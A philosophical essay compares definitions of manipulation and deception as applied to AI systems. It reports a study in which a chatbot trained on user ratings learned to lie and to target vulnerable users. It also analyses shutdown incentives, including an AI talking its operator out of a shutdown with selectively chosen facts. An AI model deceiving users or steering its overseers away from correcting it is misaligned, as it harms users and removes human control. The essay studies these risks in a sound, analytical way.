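In 2025, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed how training a chatbot on its users' ratings can produce manipulation that no designer asked for. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to earn good ratings from users simulated by another language model. These users wanted emotional support, help with bookings, advice about risky behaviour or answers to political questions.

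The model reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. It told users that failed bookings had gone through, and it encouraged harmful habits in users who would reward it for doing so. In a further experiment, where only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the model learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. The researchers then tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers during training. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

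The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't show how often this happens with real people. It does show that machine intention is a practical problem. The model encouraged a vulnerable user because similar encouragement had earned good ratings before, which is the kind of explanation Pepp and colleagues require.

It also makes a 2024 remark by Klenk outdated. Klenk wrote that applications like ChatGPT could not yet adjust their output to pursue goals other than predicting text. This was questionable even then, since the same article describes how researchers had trained a language model on people's rankings of its answers. Training chatbots for other goals is now routine.

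### Does every effective system manipulate?

The other 98% of users are a problem for Klenk's definition. The model treated them properly because that earned good ratings. The aim of revealing reasons explains its good answers no better than its bad ones, so by Klenk's definition it was manipulating everybody. His comparison test does better because it singles out the conversations that worry people. A model that aimed to reveal reasons might have given most users much the same answers, but it wouldn't have encouraged an addict to use drugs.

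Klenk concedes that generative AI systems might all turn out to be manipulative on his account, and that this would be unhelpful. In *(Online) Manipulation* he had accepted that a great many sales would count as manipulation, and that even coercion might be a form of it. He argued there that "manipulative" need not be a criticism. That is consistent, but it is in tension with his later proposal that engineers should design systems for "non-manipulation". If nearly every commercial chatbot is manipulative and many are harmless, engineers need some other standard to decide which ones to fix.

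The worry is somewhat exaggerated, because it depends on what developers reward. A program trained to find correct proofs doesn't aim at an effect on anyone, so it falls outside the definition. A tutoring program trained to help students solve unfamiliar problems does aim at an effect, but its training will tend to favor methods that help students understand, so revealing reasons is arguably part of its function. The same can't be said of a chatbot trained on ratings, since people also give good ratings to flattery. Most commercial systems probably have mixed goals, and Klenk doesn't say how much of the explanation for their methods has to come from the aim of revealing reasons.

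### The three test cases

Klenk's account works best for the health assistant that tells a user to be ashamed of his meal. If the developers tried out several messages and kept the one that most reduced takeaway orders, the message is manipulative on this account. Developers who wanted to show the user his reasons would have had the assistant tell him how much salt was in the meal. For Noggle, the message is manipulative if the developers chose it because shame works, but not if they believe that the user ought to be ashamed. Hanna would probably condemn it in both cases, since hardly anyone deserves shame for ordering a takeaway.

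Klenk argues that Noggle's account fails for the web page that software assembled from test results, because the owner didn't intend to lead anyone into a mistake. Visitors who give up looking for the exit may well be acting against their better judgement, but nobody tried to make them do so. Klenk can call the page manipulative because the software kept whatever worked. He would also have to call a clear list of prices manipulative if that had won the tests.

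The case of the woman who came to prefer her AI assistant to her friends is harder. If the assistant, or the company behind it, meant her friends' cancellations to matter more to her than they should, Noggle would call the remark about them manipulative for the same reason as Jack's reminder about the layoffs, but not if it was a sincere attempt to tell her something relevant. On Klenk's account, the assistant manipulated her if training had favoured such remarks because they keep people talking, even though the remark gave her a real reason to be annoyed with her friends.

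The idea of better judgement is little help here. In the first weeks, she may have stayed in with the assistant while thinking that she ought to go out. By the end of the year she thought that staying in was best, so she was no longer acting against her judgement. If the assistant had changed her judgement quickly enough, she might never have made the mistake of acting against it. Noggle's treatment of pressure therefore works only if her judgement stays the same while the pressure is applied. Otherwise he has to say that her new preference, or the feelings behind it, fall short of an ideal for beliefs, desires or emotions.

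Klenk's account depends on what counts as a reason, though it needs no settled judgement or list of ideal mental states. In *Interpersonal Manipulation* he says that a method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what their reasons support because they recognise those reasons. Emotions as well as arguments can help with this. He admits that the notion is unfinished, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, about related accounts, that reasons may be objective or subjective, moral or prudential. An assistant trying to show the woman her reasons for going out or staying in would have to know whether those reasons depend on what she wanted a year ago or on what she wants now.

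## When the influence changes what the person wants

The case of the woman who came to prefer her AI assistant to her friends raises the problem of the standard of comparison again. Suppose that calling an influence manipulative always means comparing the target's choice with a standard, and that this standard must be either what the target wants or how she ought to reason and desire. Then nobody can identify manipulation without assuming fixed preferences or imposing a rational ideal.

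The first premise is too strong, because some definitions don't assess the choice at all. Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks someone is manipulated if a chain of events changes her behaviour as intended only because she is unaware of it. We can apply this test by asking what she would have done if she had known, without deciding whether she chose well. Eric Cave's "motive manipulation" works through unconscious motives, so whether it has occurred is a question for psychologists. Susser and his co-authors can also identify a hidden influence without assessing the choice it produced.

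But these definitions don't cover guilt trips or nagging. Noggle's and Klenk's accounts do, but they need an ideal or a view of what counts as a reason. Pepp and colleagues' condition, that a behaviour occurs because of the influence it has, needs neither, but honest advertisements also meet it. The argument is therefore a serious problem for any definition meant to include open manipulation, though it doesn't refute every definition.

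Neither standard is always a problem. What the target wants is an adequate standard for a quick sale that doesn't change the target's tastes. An ideal might also be so modest that hardly anyone would object to it, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to provide one.

### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls an AI system's statement manipulative if it tends to move someone's behaviour further from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Under those conditions, she has been shown all the relevant information available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet, and has had enough time to think, given how difficult the choice is.

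Philosophers often imagine much better conditions than Tarsney's. In his, the person sees only what is publicly available, which may not be everything relevant. She may fail to draw the right conclusions from it or reason badly in general, and she has limited time and other resources. Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could put real people in something close to them and find out what they endorse.

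Tarsney wants a subjective standard in order to avoid paternalism. If developers instead judged a system by whether it led people to justified beliefs and good choices, it might hide evidence of vaccine side effects so that people would believe, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. Or it might exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to get people to the gym. To distinguish such behavior from harmful manipulation, someone would have to make controversial judgments about rationality and the good, and Tarsney doesn't want developers or regulators to build their own answers into everyone's AI.

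Tarsney defines deception in the same way, with beliefs in place of choices. The definition has the same wording in the version *Philosophical Studies* published in 2025. Suppose a user thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a diet works, and under semi-ideal conditions she would put it at 0.6. A chatbot describes one impressive study, and her estimate rises to 0.8. The estimate moved in the right direction, but it was 0.1 from her semi-ideal belief and is now 0.2 from it, so the chatbot's statement counts as deceptive. For more complicated questions, Tarsney suggests using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In this example, the divergence measured from the semi-ideal belief rises from about 0.02 to 0.10, so the statement is deceptive by that measure too.

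Few people would call a friend deceptive for getting carried away by a good study, but Tarsney deliberately proposes stricter rules for AI than for people, partly because AI systems can mislead on a much larger scale. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions of this kind include fairly simple and less dangerous cases. He would reserve "strategic deception" for systems with internal states that work like a belief that a claim is false and a desire that someone accept it. His definition is better for researchers looking for AI systems that scheme against their developers. The distinction matters less to the user with the diet, who is equally misinformed whether or not the system has such states.

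There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two choices, as there is between two probabilities, so Tarsney uses a ranking. He compares what a person chooses after hearing an AI's statement with what she would have chosen if the AI had said nothing. The statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose something that, from a semi-ideal vantage point, she would rank as worse for her in her actual circumstances. The ranking has to be for her actual circumstances because someone who has all the information doesn't need a second opinion, but she can still think that her uninformed self should get one.

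This definition handles several earlier cases well. A patient who takes a pill on her doctor's word hasn't been manipulated if she would endorse taking it after reading about it. Applied to people as well as AI, the definition also counts it as manipulation when the father openly made his daughter feel guilty about going to New York, provided she would think, on informed reflection, that she should have gone.

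### Whose endorsement counts?

Suppose the woman with the assistant originally valued an evening with friends (A) at 6 and an evening with the assistant (B) at 4. A year later she values A at 3 and B at 8. Without the assistant's influence she would have gone on choosing A, but now she chooses B. In semi-ideal conditions, with all the information and plenty of time, her earlier self may still say that B is worse, which would mean the assistant manipulated her. Her present self, in the same conditions, may say that B is much better, which would mean it didn't. Tarsney's definition doesn't specify which self's judgment counts.

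Her answer may also depend on how we present the information. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) describes experiments by Dana Carney and Mahzarin Banaji in which people who saw two consumer goods in quick succession were more likely to choose the first. There is also some evidence that patients are more willing to have an operation when told that it has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% fatality rate. These effects might disappear if people had longer to think, but Tarsney can't assume so, because he doesn't assume that people deliberate well. Someone also has to select the information, because everything publicly available about friendship and AI companions would take years to read.

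Tarsney has a reasonable reply about order. Researchers could show the same material to different people in different orders and rely only on answers that stay the same. If the answers change with the order, there may be no fact about what people would endorse, and it would be better to admit this than to pick an order and call it neutral.

It is harder to say whether the earlier or the later self's endorsement counts. Relying on the earlier self means treating preferences as fixed again. But if the later self decides, a manipulator can escape the charge by being thorough, since a successfully brainwashed person is glad of the change. Tarsney could require both selves to endorse the change, but then almost any deep change that someone would have rejected in advance would count as manipulation, including many that people are later grateful for.

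A better reply relies on the word "tends". Researchers could give the assistant to a random half of a large group, wait a year, and then put everyone in semi-ideal conditions. If the people without the assistant mostly thought a life like the woman's was worse, that would be evidence of manipulation. This test doesn't assume that preferences stay the same, because the comparison group's tastes can also change during the year. But the result depends on the judgment of people who have never tried what they are judging, so a teacher who got her pupils to love opera might qualify as a manipulator.

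Tarsney's practical proposals avoid some of these difficulties. He says testing even one model properly would take thousands of hours of human work, and suggests training separate "defensive systems" to add missing context to AI output. When the assistant mentioned that two friends had cancelled three times since spring, such a system might have added that they had also invited her out a dozen times. That could have helped in the first month, but after a year she may know all this and not care.

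### "As judged by themselves"

Sunstein met the same problem in his work on nudges. He and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged would be better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew takes this to mean the judgment they would make after the nudge if they had all the evidence, as much time as they needed, unlimited ability to process information and no irrational habits of thought. This ideal is much more demanding than Tarsney's, and it requires the sort of judgment he wanted to avoid. Pettigrew's example is someone nudged to pay £200 a month into a pension instead of £140. Whether she would approve depends on how much she cares about her retired self, and theorists disagree about how little she can care without being irrational.

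The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein also objected in 2019 that some choices are transformative, meaning that they change what people value. Pettigrew imagines that he prefers a life without children, with its time for friends and volunteering, but knows that adopting a child would reverse this preference. The government nudges him into adopting. He loves the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test, but only because it gave him the values by which he now judges it.

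Such gladness is poor evidence even when nobody else is involved. In an example that Pettigrew adapts from Elizabeth Harman, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waited three months, there would be no such risk. She should wait, even though if she doesn't, she will probably love that child so much that she is glad she didn't.

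Pettigrew considers asking people both before and after the influence but finds this inadequate, so he turns to his earlier work on choosing by aggregate utility, which combines the values a person has at different times. With the woman's numbers and equal weights, the assistant scores 6 and friends score 4.5. Friends score higher only if her earlier values get more than five sevenths of the weight. The calculation makes the disagreement clearer, but someone still has to choose the weights and decide that an 8 now means the same as an 8 a year ago. Using the calculation to identify manipulation is also awkward, because an assistant that made her value it at 80 instead of 8 would look even more innocent.

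### Eight objectives for an AI system

AI developers face this problem whenever they train a system to satisfy people whose preferences it can change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed it mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They started with the standard model of a decision-making agent, a Markov decision process, which has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function that scores what happens. They then added the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one to another.

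In their simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores seeing them at −100, but once they have made him a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at 100. No policy is best by both his initial and his later preferences. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores at each moment will convert him despite the initial loss, as long as it plans at least three steps ahead. Such a system would also change the woman's tastes if one evening with the assistant were enough to do so. Three evenings with the assistant would score 4 + 8 + 8 = 20, against 18 for three with her friends.

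Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a developer might choose:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock people into old preferences |
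| Natural-shifts reward | The one the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that, and bad influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how preferences develop | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
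| Privileged reward | One that the developer considers correct | The developer has to make a value judgment |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have, and each must rate the AI at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

All eight approaches either reward some undesirable influence or are so cautious that the AI often can't do anything. Even respecting people's initial preferences doesn't reliably prevent influence. For example, if Derek's great ambition is to be a poet but he would hate the life once he had it, an AI that serves his initial preferences will push him into it and keep him there.

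These toy examples show only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. The model also assumes a well-defined "do nothing" policy to compare the AI with, and people can't directly express preferences about how their preferences change. On the other hand, the researchers assumed that the AI knows everyone's reward functions, so the difficulty isn't just a lack of data. They also point out that the same influence can seem desirable if we tell a different story about the same mathematics. Bob's numbers would fit someone who hates his first piano lesson and comes to love playing. This strongly supports the argument about standards, because it means we couldn't tell from a complete record of what someone wanted at each moment whether anyone had manipulated him.

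The paper compares the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback to final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. The chatbot that Carroll and Marcus Williams later trained on user ratings shows the danger of this approach.

### Talking an operator out of a shutdown

The problem is more serious when the person being influenced is supposed to control the AI. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea of an AI system that lets its programmers correct it or shut it down. One requirement is that the system must not attempt to manipulate or deceive them. The paper doesn't define manipulation, but it explains why a system might attempt it.

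Suppose that running normally is worth 10 to the system, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. The system can reduce that chance to 10% by persuading them not to press it, but doing so lowers the value of running normally to 9. If obeying a shutdown command is worth only 2, leaving them alone is worth 6 on average and persuading them is worth 8.3. If obeying is also worth 10, leaving them alone is worth 10 and persuading them only 9.1. But if obeying is worth too much, the system has an incentive to get itself shut down. One approach is therefore to make the system indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, though Soares and colleagues didn't regard the wider problem as solved.

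They also explain why defining manipulation and penalising it isn't enough. A system that still has the goal of influencing its programmers will look for methods the definition misses. If the penalty covered only hidden influence, for example, the system could use guilt openly.

Suppose an AI runs a water treatment plant, and an operator is about to shut it down because a sensor shows contamination. The AI tells her that the sensor is new, that this model has a known fault, and that a shutdown would leave the town without water for six hours. All of this is true, and she decides against the shutdown. The AI has made a shutdown less likely, but Soares and colleagues say that this alone doesn't make an action manipulative. A system might, for instance, reassure its programmers by taking extra care to make its subsystems correctable.

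Tarsney's definition is useful here because it covers misleading selections of true facts, so the answer depends on what the AI left out. If the AI had misread two other sensors that week, an operator who knew this might prefer to shut it down and check. But an operator facing possible contamination may not have enough time to think, and she should be able to press the button even if she would have decided otherwise after a week's thought. An AI that ignored her because it had predicted what she would decide on reflection wouldn't be corrigible.

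Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives the sceptical answer in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He thinks people call an influence manipulation when they trace the resulting action to someone else's free will instead of the person's own. They imagine free will as having no causes, so the distinction will mean less and less to an AI that understands what causes people's desires. Such an AI might gradually change what its operators value and regard this as helpful advice.

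Byrnes considers several alternatives and rejects them for his purposes. Penalising any change in people's values would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Comparing people's conclusions with what they would think after unlimited reflection may be a sensible standard, but he doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it. Making the AI indifferent to what people end up wanting fits our intuitions well, but he wants AI to explain difficult and unwelcome truths, and doubts it could do this without caring whether people come to understand them.

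Some readers were more hopeful. One suggested telling the AI not to do anything its user would consider manipulative and to report borderline cases so that the user could decide. Another objected that the AI could steer the user away from asking the right questions. The first reader answered that a system whose strongest motive is to follow instructions wouldn't try to do that. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers can reliably give a system that motive.

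Two papers from 2025 offer more specific guidance. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* proposes training AI to act in ways that are easy to reverse, plainly visible and understandable to someone who takes time to think. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests training it to volunteer whatever it expects its users or developers would want to know. By that standard, the AI at the water plant should mention both the faulty sensor and its own two errors.

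Honesty doesn't guarantee a good decision, though. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a proof about an AI that sends a truthful message, waits for permission and always obeys. Its overseer approves every action, although each is worth −2 and switching off would be worth −1, so the overseer always gets the worse result. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, a forum page about a research prize, includes a similar doubt about whether avoiding manipulation is enough to ensure that people can give adequate instructions.

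The sceptics are probably right that no definition will settle every case, but developers can still test for one-sided advice. They could give the water plant's AI many simulated emergencies, half of which call for a shutdown, and check whether it reports the facts as readily when they favour a shutdown as when they count against one. Developers would need to decide which facts are relevant, but they would need much less of a theory about what the operator ought to want. The test wouldn't detect a change in an operator's values over years of working with a system she had grown fond of. To guard against that, the plant could give a second shutdown button to someone who has never talked to the AI, though that person would know less about the plant.
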